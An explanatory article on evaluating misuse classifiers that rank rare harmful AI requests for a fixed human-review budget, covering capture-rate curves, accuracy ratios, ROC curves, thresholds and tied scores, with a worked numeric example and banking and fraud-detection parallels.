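# Capture-rate curves, accuracy ratios and ROC curves for ranking rare harmful requests under a fixed review budget

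## Rare harmful requests and a fixed number of human reviews

A misuse classifier is a program that scores each request sent to an AI system, or each answer the system returns. A higher score means the item is more likely to be harmful. Developers use these scores partly to choose which items their staff should read. Harmful requests are rare and staff can read only a small fraction of the traffic, so a useful classifier ranks as many harmful items as possible near the top, where staff will read them.

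A capture-rate curve shows how well a classifier ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. The curve comes from banking, where risk modellers call it the cumulative accuracy profile and use it to check whether a credit score places the borrowers who later default at the risky end of the list. They often summarise it with a single number, the accuracy ratio. Machine-learning researchers tend to use a related graph, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the area under it. All of these are calculated from the same four counts, which in misuse detection come from a review queue.

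### The review queue

In the simplest queue, the classifier scores everything that arrived during the day, a program sorts the items from highest score to lowest, and people read from the top until their time runs out, leaving the rest unread. *PairAudit* (2026), a paper on how to direct people who check a classifier's labels, sets up the problem in the same way. There are N items and a budget of H reviews, with H smaller than N. Each review counts equally against the budget, and reviewers check the first H items on a ranked list. The paper's baseline ranks items by how unsure the classifier is of its own label, while a misuse queue ranks them by how harmful they look, but in both cases reviewers work down the list until the budget runs out.

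AI developers do have people review cases flagged by automated systems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag ChatGPT accounts and conversations, and trained staff who assess each flagged case in context. The staff decide whether the case breaks the usage policies, needs a closer look, or can be dismissed or moved down the list. OpenAI doesn't say there how much traffic it handles, how many reviewers it has, or in what order they read the cases.

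Human reviewers cannot read every message. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's paper on a tool for summarising how people use its Claude models, reports that users were already sending millions of messages a day, too many for a team of any size to study by hand. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it has to review.

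A developer can also let software block requests on its own, which is a different task from ranking them for human review. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a detector that uses little compute screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activations. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which makes the final judgement with no person involved. The limits on automatic blocking are compute and the patience of harmless users, not human reading time. In a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. At that rate, ten million harmless queries would produce about 5,000 refusals, more than a small team could read in a day.

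Many services need both automatic blocking and a queue for human review. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block certain answers automatically and a separate process that sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to "a small team" that can ban accounts. The same classifier could work well for one purpose and badly for the other, because blocking depends on which requests fall above and below a single score, while the review queue depends on the order of the highest-scoring items.

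### A running example and its table of counts

A hypothetical service receives 10,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The prevalence, or base rate, usually written π, is the share of all requests that are harmful, which here is 1 in 100,000. (No real developer knows π exactly, because most requests go unread, and estimating it is a separate problem.) The reviewers can read 1,000 requests a day, which is the review budget. The review share, b, is the review budget divided by the total number of requests, which here is 1 in 10,000.

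The developer is choosing between two classifiers. When the developer sorts a day's requests by classifier A's scores, 60 of the 100 harmful requests are in the top 1,000. With classifier B's scores, only 20 are. These round figures are invented, but the day's other results follow from them.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | harmful, reviewed | 60 | 20 |
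| False positives (FP) | harmless, reviewed | 940 | 980 |
| False negatives (FN) | harmful, not reviewed | 40 | 80 |
| True negatives (TN) | harmless, not reviewed | 9,998,960 | 9,998,920 |
| Capture rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 20% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 6% | 2% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.0094% | 0.0098% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 99.9902% | 99.9894% |

"Positive" here means that an item is in the reviewed part of the list. The capture rate is the share of all harmful items that reviewers reach. Other fields mostly call it recall or the true-positive rate. Precision is the share of reviewed items that are harmful. Reviewers read about 17 requests for each harmful one with classifier A, and 50 with classifier B. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that reviewers read, which is tiny for both classifiers because there are almost ten million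 harmless items.

Once the budget and the number of harmful requests are fixed, a single cell of the table determines the other three. Move one more harmful request into the top 1,000 and one harmless request has to leave it. Precision and capture rate are therefore tied together:

precision = capture rate × π / b

For classifier A, precision is 60% × 1/10, or 6%. Precision cannot exceed π/b, which is 10% here, even if the classifier makes no mistakes, because there are only 100 harmful requests and 1,000 reviews.

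Whether 6% or 10% is good enough depends on the reviewers. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025), a paper on alarm systems for hospital patients, cites a survey of critical-care physicians in South Korea whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of alarms should be genuine. Staff who meet too many false alarms may start to ignore all of them. To reach that figure in the running example, reviewers would have to stop after about 350 requests, even with a perfect classifier. The hospital figure may not apply to misuse reviewers, because reading flagged requests is their whole job, while doctors on a ward have other work. Still, at a low enough prevalence, reviewers spend most of their day on harmless requests however good the ranking is.

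Ratigan and colleagues warn that readers can't tell from rates alone whether a classifier stays within review capacity, which is an absolute number of alerts, or how precise it is. Both checks require the numbers of harmful and harmless items. If a developer publishes the true-positive and false-positive rates but not the prevalence, readers can't work out what a reviewer would find in the queue.

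Random selection provides a baseline. If the team picked its 1,000 requests at random, it would read one in ten thousand requests and, on average, the same share of the harmful ones, so it would find a harmful request about once every hundred days. Classifier B is weaker than A, but it finds 2,000 times as many harmful requests as random selection would.

The example assumes that every review takes the same time, every harmful request matters equally, and reviewers never make mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also assumes perfect reviewers, because reviewer error would obscure how the thresholds, the scores and the budget interact. That is a fair reason for a first pass, but equal importance is harder to defend, since a list ordered only by how likely each request is to be harmful can put a trivial violation ahead of a grave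 one. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), on human checks of language-model answers, argues that the order of review should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, its impact, what a reviewer could do about it, and what the review costs.

### Why accuracy is no use here

Accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier gets right, can be very high even for a program that catches no harmful requests. A program that flags nothing is wrong about the 100 harmful requests and right about the other 9,999,900, so it is 99.999% accurate.

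If every reviewed item counts as a prediction of harm, classifier A makes 980 errors (940 harmless requests in the queue and 40 harmful ones outside it), for an accuracy of 99.9902%. A perfect ranker would put all 100 harmful requests first, but the reviewers would still read 900 harmless ones after them. Its accuracy would be 99.991%, which is lower than that of the program that does nothing.

This happens because sending a batch of items to review raises accuracy only if more than half of them are harmful, and precision here cannot exceed 10%. A's accuracy is 99.9902% and B's is 99.9894%, a difference of 0.0008 percentage points. A reader comparing those figures would be unlikely to guess that A catches three times as many harmful requests as B.

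### Fixed budget and fixed threshold

Many alert systems use a fixed threshold instead of a sorted list, sending any item that scores above, say, 0.9 to a reviewer. The number of reviews then varies with the traffic. Under a fixed budget, the number of reviews is set in advance, and the cut-off score varies instead.

On an ordinary day, reviewing every request above a score threshold can be the same as reviewing the 1,000 highest-scoring requests. Suppose that 1,000 requests score above 0.9 under classifier A, including 60 of the day's 100 harmful requests, and the developer sets the threshold there. Then a product launch doubles the traffic, with harmful and harmless requests in the same proportions as before. This puts 2,000 requests above the threshold, 120 of them harmful. If the reviewers read these requests as they arrive and stop after 1,000, they read about 60 of the day's 200 harmful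 requests, so the capture rate drops from 60% to 30%. They would have caught more by waiting for all 2,000 and reading the 1,000 with the highest scores, provided that the higher-scoring half contained more harmful requests than the lower-scoring half.

On a day with half the usual traffic, only 500 requests exceed the threshold, so the reviewers have nothing to do for half their shift, even though they could read the next 500 requests on the list.

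*Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule for payment fraud, where transactions arrive in sequence and inspectors can examine only a limited share of them. Let q be the share of all items that score above the threshold and c the share of harmful items that do. If q is no larger than b, the share of items the team can review, the team reads everything above the threshold and the capture rate is c. If q is larger, the team runs out of time and the capture rate falls to c × b/q. On the day of the product launch, q is still 1 in 10,000 but b has shrunk to 1 in 20,000, so the capture rate is 60% × ½, or 30%. The best fixed threshold makes q equal to b, so that on average the alerts fill the budget.

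If requests arrive independently, a threshold that sends an average of 1,000 a day to review will typically send between about 970 and 1,030, so chance variation barely matters with a budget that large. Lasting changes in traffic matter much more, and fraud teams know them well. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) reports that banks with static thresholds frequently exceed their processing capacity and drop real fraud alerts, with dropped alerts at times well above 30% of capacity.

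A rise in prevalence can also overload reviewers. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, varied the fraud rate while keeping the team of six analysts and all the alert rules the same. The rules ranked in the same order at half, one and two times the starting rate. At five times, a rule designed around the team's capacity raised 1,405 alerts a day against a cap of 900. The simulation used a few runs per setting, but it illustrates how a threshold tends to overload reviewers when there is most for them to find.

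Under a fixed budget, one request may be reviewed while another with the same score is not, because the second arrived on a busier day. Sorting a full day's list also means waiting until the day ends, and a user may have done the harm by then. Because of this delay, Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat end-of-day sorting as impractical for payments but useful as an upper limit for comparison. They compared it with a moving threshold, which depends on how many inspections remain and how much of the day is left. On a public set of online purchases, 3.5% of them fraudulent, the share of fraud caught by the moving threshold was within 0.01 of the upper limit, and the share caught by the best fixed threshold was within 0.05. Fraud in those data was 3,500 times as common as harm is in the running example, so these margins may not hold there.

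The running example uses the end-of-day list, so the 60% and the 20% are the most that a team with 1,000 reviews could expect to catch using each classifier's scores. A team that has to act while requests are still coming in would catch somewhat less.

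## How a capture-rate curve is drawn

When the team reads 1,000 requests a day, classifier A catches 60% of the harmful requests and classifier B catches 20%. With 500 or 5,000 reviews, both figures would change, and B might overtake A. A capture-rate curve shows the capture rate for every possible budget. Its horizontal axis is the share of all requests that people review, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Its vertical axis is the capture rate.

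### Ten requests, read in order

Ten requests are enough to draw a curve by hand. *Performance Measures for Binary Classification* (Berrar, 2024) gives an example with ten scored cases, five of them positive. In the table below, the positive cases stand for harmful requests, and reviewers read from the highest score down.

| Reviews so far | Score of latest request | Harmful? | Harmful requests found | Share reviewed | Capture rate | False-positive rate |
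|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1 | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.80 | yes | 2 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.75 | no | 2 | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 3 | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.50 | yes | 4 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.45 | no | 4 | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 7 | 0.30 | no | 4 | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | 0.25 | yes | 5 | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 9 | 0.20 | no | 5 | 90% | 100% | 80% |
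| 10 | 0.10 | no | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each row gives one point on the curve, with the share reviewed on the horizontal axis and the capture rate on the vertical axis. Each review moves the curve a tenth of the way to the right. If the request is harmful, the curve also rises by a fifth of the full height, because there are five harmful requests in all. Otherwise it stays level. With straight lines joining the points, the curve rises for the first two reviews, stays level for the third, rises for the fourth and fifth, and reaches the top at the eighth. Every capture-rate curve ends in the top right corner, because a team that reviews every request finds all the harmful ones, still assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

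A capture-rate curve depends only on the order in which the scores rank the requests. Shmueli (2019), in *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications*, points out that the scores need not be accurate probabilities. A classifier could give a score of 0.99 to requests that are harmful only 6% of the time and still have an excellent curve, as long as requests with lower scores are harmful less often.

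The procedure is the same for the service in the running example, but with ten million rows. Each review moves the curve right by one ten-millionth of the horizontal axis, and each of the 100 harmful requests raises it by one percentage point.

### The formula

Pick any score and suppose that reviewers read every item with that score or a higher one. They read a share TPR of the harmful items and a share FPR of the harmless items. Harmful items make up π of the total and harmless items make up 1 − π, so the curve passes through the point

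x = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, y = TPR

Lowering the cutoff score from the highest score to the lowest traces the whole curve. After four reviews in the list of ten, TPR is 60% and FPR is 20%. Half of the requests are harmful, so the review share x is 30% + 10%, or 40%, as in the table. For classifier A at 1,000 reviews, harmful requests contribute 0.0006% of all traffic to x and harmless ones contribute 0.0094%, for a total of 0.01%. C(b) is the height of the curve at review share b, so C(0.01%) is 60% for classifier A.

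Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, gives the same definition in terms of alarms. TPR is the hit rate, FPR is the false-alarm rate, and x is the alarm rate, the share of all items that set off an alarm. The capture-rate curve plots the hit rate against the alarm rate, and the ROC curve plots it against the false-alarm rate. Scores in the banking papers generally run the other way. A high credit score usually means a safe borrower, so banks count from the lowest score up.

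### Where the curve comes from

Sobehart, Keenan and Stein set out the method in *Benchmarking Quantitative Default Risk Models* (2000), published by the credit-rating agency Moody's. In *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems* (2003), Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche referred readers to that document for a detailed explanation and added a formal definition, in which straight lines join the points. They called the cumulative accuracy profile (CAP) the most popular validation technique then in use. Regulators had just proposed letting banks use their internal ratings to set capital reserves, so supervisors needed ways to tell good rating systems from bad ones.

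The graph has many names. Burakov (2026), in *The Gini–Bayes Connection*, traces one line of work to another Moody's document of 2000, by Falkenstein, Boral and Carty, which uses the term "power curve". *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*, a working paper of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, also lists "Gini curve" and "Lorenz curve". The name "Lorenz curve" can confuse readers because actuaries often sort from the lowest prediction up, which makes their curve bend below the diagonal, while a CAP bends above it. According to *Appraising Credit Ratings* (2016), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, CAP analysis is more common than ROC analysis in finance, while many other fields use ROC curves.

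Marketers call the same curve a cumulative gains chart. It shows a company that can afford to post 10,000 catalogues what share of the likely buyers it will reach, just as it shows a review team what share of the harmful requests it will find. Shmueli describes two forms of the chart, one with percentages on both axes and one with numbers of customers, and warns that papers and software use "gains" and "lift" interchangeably.

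Machine learning researchers rarely use gains or lift charts. A keyword search by Wu, reproduced by Shmueli, found 98 papers with these charts in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery and 57,310 that mentioned ROC, sensitivity, specificity or recall. The gap is probably smaller than these counts suggest, because the search did not include "cumulative accuracy profile" and "recall" is also an everyday word, but it would have to be hundreds of times smaller to change the conclusion.

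Geographers use a closely related curve called the total operating characteristic, which Pontius and Si introduced in 2014. It plots the number of correctly flagged items against the total number flagged, so all four cells of the table of counts can be read as distances on the graph. Classifier A's point would be 1,000 across and 60 up. Its height is the 60 harmful requests found, and the vertical distance from the point up to a line at 100 is the 40 missed. The horizontal distance left to the line that a perfect classifier would follow is the 940 harmless requests in the queue. The remaining 9,998,960 harmless requests, which were not flagged, lie to the right of the point.

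### The random and perfect rankers

A capture-rate curve is easier to judge beside two reference curves. The first is for a random ranker, which orders the items by chance. A reviewer who reads the first tenth of its list finds, on average, a tenth of the harmful items, so its average curve is the diagonal, y = x. The curve from a single shuffle will stray from the diagonal, sometimes a long way if there are only a few harmful items.

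The perfect ranker puts every harmful item first. Until the harmful items run out, each review finds one, so reviewing a share x of the items finds a share x/π of the harmful ones. The curve reaches 100% at x = π and stays there, so its corner is at that point and not in the top left corner of the plot, as Burakov stresses. In the list of ten, the corner comes after five reviews. In Burakov's example, a loan portfolio with 20 defaults among 115 borrowers, it comes at 17.4%, and in the running example it comes after 100 requests, or 0.001% of the day's traffic.

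With a review share of b, then, no ranking can capture more than

min(1, b/π)

In the running example b is ten times π, so the ceiling is 100%. If the service received 5,000 harmful requests a day instead of 100, the team could still read only 1,000 requests, and the ceiling would fall to 20%. A classifier that captured 18% would then look poor on the plot, even though a better one could capture little more without additional reviewers. Dividing the capture rate by the ceiling corrects for this.

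The ceiling depends on π, and so does the model's own curve, because π enters the formula for x. *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* warns that comparing these curves by eye across different loan portfolios may therefore mislead. The effect can be very large in misuse detection. Suppose a developer tests classifier A on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless requests, with the score at the bottom of the day's queue as the cutoff. If the two rates are the same as in the service, about 600 harmful requests and one harmless request score above the cutoff. This puts the point at 6% across and 60% up, almost exactly on the perfect ranker's line for a test set that is 10% harmful. In the service, 94 of every 100 requests above the same cutoff are harmless.

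Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, concludes that a tool that depends on the overall default rate can be used only on samples with the right proportion of defaulters. The ROC curve has no such requirement. A developer who has measured TPR and FPR on an artificial test set can still plot the capture-rate curve for the real service by putting a good estimate of the real π into the formula.

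### What the curve gives at a budget

To use the curve, find the review share b on the horizontal axis and read off the height, C(b). Dividing that height by b gives the lift:

lift = C(b)/b

Lift is the number of times more harmful items the team finds than it would by reading the same number at random. On the graph, it is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the curve at b. Precision is the lift multiplied by the prevalence. The four rankers give these results at 1,000 reviews a day:

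| Ranker | Capture rate C(b) | Lift | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01% | 1 | 0.001% |
| Classifier B | 20% | 2,000 | 2% |
| Classifier A | 60% | 6,000 | 6% |
| Perfect | 100% | 10,000 | 10% |

A lift of 2,000 is far higher than is usual in marketing. In Shmueli's example, the best tenth of the customer list has a lift of 4.5 and the best half has a lift of about 1.6. Lift can never exceed 1/b, so a team that reads a tenth of the list can reach a lift of at most 10, while one that reads a ten-thousandth could in principle reach 10,000. Lifts at different budgets are therefore not comparable, and a large lift at a tiny budget may still leave most harmful requests unread, as it does for classifier B.

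The slope of the curve also helps in deciding how large the budget should be, because it describes the next items on the list rather than the average of those already read. Burakov uses Bayes' theorem to show that the slope at any point in the ranking equals the default rate there divided by the overall default rate. In his loan portfolio, the riskiest grade contains 8.7% of the borrowers and 25% of the defaults, so the first stretch of the curve has a slope of 2.875. Multiplying this by the overall default rate of 17.4% gives the default rate in that grade, 50%.

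Suppose the second 1,000 requests on classifier A's list included 10 more harmful ones. The curve would rise from 60% to 70% as the review share went from 0.01% to 0.02%, a slope of 1,000. Multiplying that slope by π gives a precision of 1% for the second 1,000 requests. A manager who looked only at the average precision for all 2,000 reviews, 3.5%, might not notice that the people reviewing the second 1,000 were reading 100 requests for each harmful one.

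On a well-ordered list the slope only falls. If it rises further down, the reviewers would have done better to read the later stretch first. Small rises are often chance, like the one at the fourth request in the list of ten, but a lasting one means that the ranking doesn't make full use of the information in the scores. Engelmann and colleagues found a case in the Bundesbank's records of company accounts, where sorting companies by the change in their sales relative to their assets gave an area under the ROC curve of 58.57% for predicting insolvency. When they re-sorted the companies by how much more common each value was among those that failed, the area rose to 61.27%. A developer could re-sort misuse scores in the same way if, for example, requests rated 8 out of 10 were harmful more often than those rated 9.

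Two curves may cross, so that one classifier is better for the first 100 reviews and another for the next 900. Shmueli, citing Provost and Fawcett, warns against taking the first 100 requests from one list and the next 900 from the other, because each curve depends on its own ordering. Some of the 900 requests from the second list may be ones the team has already read. A developer has to combine the two scores into one ranking and draw a new curve for it.

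### Tied scores

The procedure so far assumes that every item has a different score. Many misuse scores come from a language model that rates each request with a whole number from 1 to 10, so among ten million requests, huge numbers must tie. If the budget runs out in the middle of a tie, the ranking doesn't determine which of the tied requests people will read.

Suppose a rater gives a 10 to 200 of the day's requests, 30 of them harmful, and a 9 to another 4,000, 40 of them harmful. The team reviews all the 10s and has 800 reviews left for the 9s. The capture rate is 70% if the 40 harmful requests happen to come first among the 9s and 30% if they come last.

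The usual solution is to mark a point on the curve only at the end of each tied group and to join the points with straight lines. In this example, the line runs from 30% at 200 reviews to 70% at 4,200. The budget of 1,000 is a fifth of the way along it, which gives a capture rate of 38%. This is also the average result if the team picks the remaining 800 requests at random from the 4,000 that are tied. It would review a fifth of the tied group, so it can expect to find a fifth of the 40 harmful requests there, or 8, in addition to the first 30. The line is straight because the expected number found grows in proportion to the number of tied requests reviewed. The actual total varies by chance, and on any one day the team would typically find between 33 and 43.

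Salis (2025) handles ties in the same way in *Measures of Predictive Accuracy*, a study note for actuarial exams. Ten insurance policies in the note have only six different predictions, so Salis adds up the tied policies before plotting. The straight line fits the assumption that there is no better way to order policies with the same prediction. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which deals with insurance prices, also joins points with straight lines, but defines two versions of the curve that can differ only when there are ties.

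Skipping this step can badly inflate a result. Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order. Test files often list their harmful examples first, and such a program would then put those examples at the front of every tie. The developer in the example would report 70% instead of 38%.

A tie at the top of the list can make a ranking nearly useless to a small team. Engelmann and colleagues divided companies into 20 grades of roughly equal size, which is reasonably fine for a bank that has to decide how to treat every borrower. With ten million daily requests, each of 20 equal grades would hold 500,000. If the top grade contained all 100 harmful requests, a team reading 1,000 requests a day at random from that grade would find one about every five days, for a capture rate of 0.2%. Coarse grades do have advantages for banks, since Tasche notes that staff can adjust them by hand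 and that they tend to be more stable over time. But a review queue needs fine distinctions among the highest scores, which a developer could get by averaging several ratings of each top-rated request or by adding a second classifier to break the ties.

### Why it looks like a ROC curve when harm is rare

For any given threshold, the capture-rate curve and the ROC curve have a point at the same height, TPR. The only difference is how far across it lies. Subtracting FPR from the formula for x gives

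x − FPR = π·(TPR − FPR)

TPR and FPR both lie between 0 and 1, so this horizontal gap cannot exceed π. In the list of ten, where half of the requests are harmful, the capture-rate curve's horizontal position after four reviews is 40% and the ROC curve's is 20%. The two curves move closer together as harmful requests become rarer, and Tasche notes that they coincide when the prevalence is zero.

At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the capture-rate and ROC curves already look identical on an ordinary plot. Classifier A's point is at 0.01% on the horizontal axis of the capture-rate plot and 0.0094% on that of the ROC plot, a gap of about a hundredth of a pixel if the plot is 2,000 pixels wide. The curves can be far apart vertically, but only in a strip too narrow to draw. For example, after 50 reviews a perfect ranker has captured 50% of the harmful requests, while its ROC curve is already at 100%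 at the same horizontal position.

The bigger problem is that the whole review budget also falls in a narrow strip at the left edge of the plot, where a thousand reviews out of ten million requests take up a fifth of a pixel. The visible part of the curve shows what would happen if the team read thousands or millions more requests than it can, while the difference between catching 60% and catching 20% within the budget is too small to see. Switching from a ROC curve to a capture-rate curve doesn't fix this by itself.

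*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* subtracts the diagonal from two nearly identical curves to make them easier to compare. This works for insurance prices, where the differences between the curves are spread across the plot. For classifiers A and B, it would lower each point by 0.01 percentage points and leave both points within the same fifth of a pixel.

A logarithmic horizontal axis solves the problem by giving every tenfold increase the same width. The axis can't include zero, so it starts at one review and reaches ten million in seven equal steps. The perfect ranker reaches the top after two steps, at 100 reviews. The budget of 1,000 reviews is at the third step, where classifier A, at 60%, and classifier B, at 20%, are now clearly apart. The random ranker's diagonal becomes a curve that stays near the bottom for most of the width, reaches 10% at a million reviews, and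 then rises steeply to 100%. The drawback is that equal distances no longer represent equal numbers of reviews. The step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100, but it adds 9,000 reviews instead of 90.

On a linear axis marked in numbers of reviews and cut off at, say, 2,000, equal distances represent equal numbers of reviews. This axis is probably easier for a manager to use when deciding how many people to hire, and it leaves out only traffic that the team would not have read anyway. However, numbers of reviews are harder to compare from day to day, because 1,000 reviews are 0.01% of an ordinary day's traffic but 0.005% on the day of the product launch. A plot in these units should therefore also show how many requests arrived and how many were harmful.

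## The accuracy ratio and why prevalence cancels out of it

A capture-rate curve has a different height for every budget, and a developer choosing between a dozen classifiers may want a single number for each. Banks generally use the accuracy ratio (AR), which compares two areas on the plot. One lies between the model's curve and the random ranker's diagonal. The other lies between the perfect ranker's curve and the same diagonal. Since the area under the diagonal is ½,

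AR = (area under the model's curve − ½) / (area under the perfect ranker's curve − ½)

A perfect ranker has an AR of 1 and a random ranker has an average AR of 0. A ranker that tends to put harmful items at the bottom has a negative AR. In the list of ten requests, the area under the curve is 0.65 and the area under the perfect ranker's curve is 0.75, so the AR is (0.65 − 0.5)/(0.75 − 0.5), or 0.6.

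Software often reports the accuracy ratio (AR) under another name, such as the Gini coefficient or Somers' D. Somers' D is a general measure of how well two orderings agree, and the Basel Committee notes that it equals the AR when there are only two outcomes, such as default and survival.

### The proof

The AR equals 2·AUC − 1, where AUC is the area under the ROC curve. Engelmann and colleagues prove this by cutting both areas into vertical strips.

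Suppose the scores sort all items into k groups, with the most suspicious group first. If no scores tie, each group is a single item. After the first i groups, reviewers have read a share Tᵢ of the harmful items, a share Fᵢ of the harmless items and a share Xᵢ of all items. All three shares start at 0 and end at 1.

On the ROC plot, each group adds a strip as wide as the increase in F. Its average height is halfway between the old and new values of T. Adding up the strips gives

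AUC = Σ ½(Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁)(Fᵢ − Fᵢ₋₁)

The strips under the capture-rate curve have the same heights but different widths:

area = Σ ½(Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁)(Xᵢ − Xᵢ₋₁)

The formula for x from the previous section splits each width into a harmful part and a harmless part:

Xᵢ − Xᵢ₋₁ = π(Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁) + (1 − π)(Fᵢ − Fᵢ₋₁)

Substituting this into the previous line turns the harmless part into (1 − π)·AUC and leaves a sum for the harmful part:

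area = (1 − π)·AUC + π·Σ ½(Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁)(Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁)

Each term of that sum equals ½(Tᵢ² − Tᵢ₋₁²). When the terms are added, everything cancels except the last square, which is 1, and the first, which is 0, so the sum is ½. (The printed proof has a wrong subscript here, which puts non-defaulters in a term that should refer to defaulters.) The area under the capture-rate curve is therefore

area = (1 − π)·AUC + π/2

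The perfect ranker's curve has its corner at x = π, so the area under it is a triangle of π/2 plus a rectangle of 1 − π. Subtracting ½ leaves (1 − π)/2. Subtracting ½ from the model's area leaves (1 − π)(AUC − ½). Dividing one by the other gives

AR = (1 − π)(AUC − ½) / ((1 − π)/2) = 2·AUC − 1

The factor 1 − π appears in both areas, so it cancels when one is divided by the other.

*A Note on the Area under the Gains Chart* (Lloyd, 2018) reaches the same result faster by averaging along the plot's vertical axis. To capture a share y of the harmful items, reviewers have to read those items, which are π·y of the traffic, and all the harmless items that rank above the cutoff. The share of traffic they read, averaged over y from 0 to 1, is π/2 + (1 − π)(1 − AUC), which is the area above the capture-rate curve. Lloyd's example is a detector of forged banknotes, tested on 610 forged and 762 genuine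 notes. The area under its ROC curve is 0.875, but the area under its capture-rate curve is only 0.708, because 44.4% of the notes are forged. At that prevalence, even a perfect detector's area would exceed the diagonal's by only 0.278. This detector's area exceeds it by 0.208, so the AR is 0.208/0.278, or 0.75, which equals 2 × 0.875 − 1.

The result depends on drawing straight lines across tied scores. Tasche worked out what happens if the curve instead jumps to its full new height at the start of each tied group. The AR then has an extra term that depends on prevalence, and its value can be absurd. A classifier that gave every request the same score would have an AR of 1/(1 − π), which is higher than the AR of 1 for a perfect ranker with no tied scores.

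### Pairs of requests

The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half.

The list of ten shows why. At each harmless request, the ROC curve moves right by a fifth of the horizontal axis, at a height equal to the share of harmful requests that rank above that request. For the five harmless requests, those shares are 40%, 80%, 80%, 100% and 100%. Their average, 80%, is the AUC. Counting pairs of one harmful and one harmless request gives the same answer, since the harmful request ranks higher in 20 of the 25 pairs.

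The AR is the chance that the harmful item ranks higher minus the chance that the harmless one does. In the list of ten, that is 80% − 20%, or 0.6. *Appraising Credit Ratings* lists the AUC's natural interpretation as an advantage over CAP analysis. That seems too strong a criticism of the AR, because a difference between two probabilities is not much harder to understand than one probability.

Either number can mislead when there are millions of harmless requests. If a classifier has an AUC of 0.95, a harmful request outranks 95% of the harmless ones on average. In the running example, the other 5% are half a million requests a day. The AUC would have to be higher than 0.9999 for a harmful request to have fewer than 1,000 harmless ones above it on average.

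### The same AR at any prevalence

The proof implies that the AR does not depend on prevalence, even though the capture-rate curve does. Dividing by the perfect ranker's area removes the dependence. The AR and the AUC contain the same information and always rank classifiers in the same order.

For example, suppose classifier A's ROC curve runs straight from the origin to its point at the budget (0.0094% across and 60% up), then straight to the top right corner. The table compares the service with the artificial test set from the previous section.

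| Classifier A | Service | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.001% | 10% |
| Share of items above the cutoff | 0.01% | 6% |
| Precision above the cutoff | 6% | 99.9% |
| Area under the capture-rate curve | 0.800 | 0.770 |
| Area under the perfect ranker's curve | 0.999995 | 0.950 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AR | 0.60 | 0.60 |

These two queues have the same AR, even though reviewers would experience them completely differently. Reporting an AR instead of an AUC therefore does not adjust for the rarity of harmful requests, even though the AR is computed from a curve that depends on it.

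One version of the AR does change with prevalence. Bemmann (2005), in *Verbesserung der Vergleichbarkeit von Schätzgüteergebnissen von Insolvenzprognosestudien*, a study of how to compare bankruptcy forecasts, reports that Moody's divided the model's area by ½ instead of by the perfect ranker's area, which gives (1 − π) times the usual AR. Moody's wanted a measure that would stay the same if default rates rose by the same factor in every rating grade. Bemmann objects with an example in which 90% of companies are in a grade with no defaults and 10% are in a grade where a fifth default. If default rates were five times as high, every company in the second grade would default and the ratings would be perfect. The curve is the same in both cases, so Moody's version stays at 0.90, while the usual AR rises from 0.918 to 1.

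At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the two versions differ by a thousandth of a percent. But on a test set that is half harmful, Moody's version would give classifier A an AR of 0.30 instead of 0.60, so a developer comparing published figures needs to know which version each figure uses.

### An average over every possible budget

The area under the capture-rate curve is the curve's average height. It is therefore the capture rate a team could expect if it picked its review share uniformly at random between 0 and 100%.

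Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, study this kind of random draw as one of several ways to set a threshold. They call it the rate-uniform method, and point out that it amounts to picking an item at random and using its score as the cutoff. With probability π the chosen item is harmful, and on average half of the harmful items rank above it. With probability 1 − π it is harmless, and the average share of harmful items above it is the AUC. The expected capture rate is then

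π/2 + (1 − π)·AUC

This is the area from the proof, and the argument explains where its two terms come from.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider the method reasonable when nobody will know anything about the conditions in which the classifier will run. But a review team knows roughly how many requests it can read. In the running example, a random budget would average five million reviews a day, 5,000 times the team's capacity, and only one draw in 10,000 would be within that capacity. Averaging over only the budgets the team could have gives the truncated accuracy ratio.

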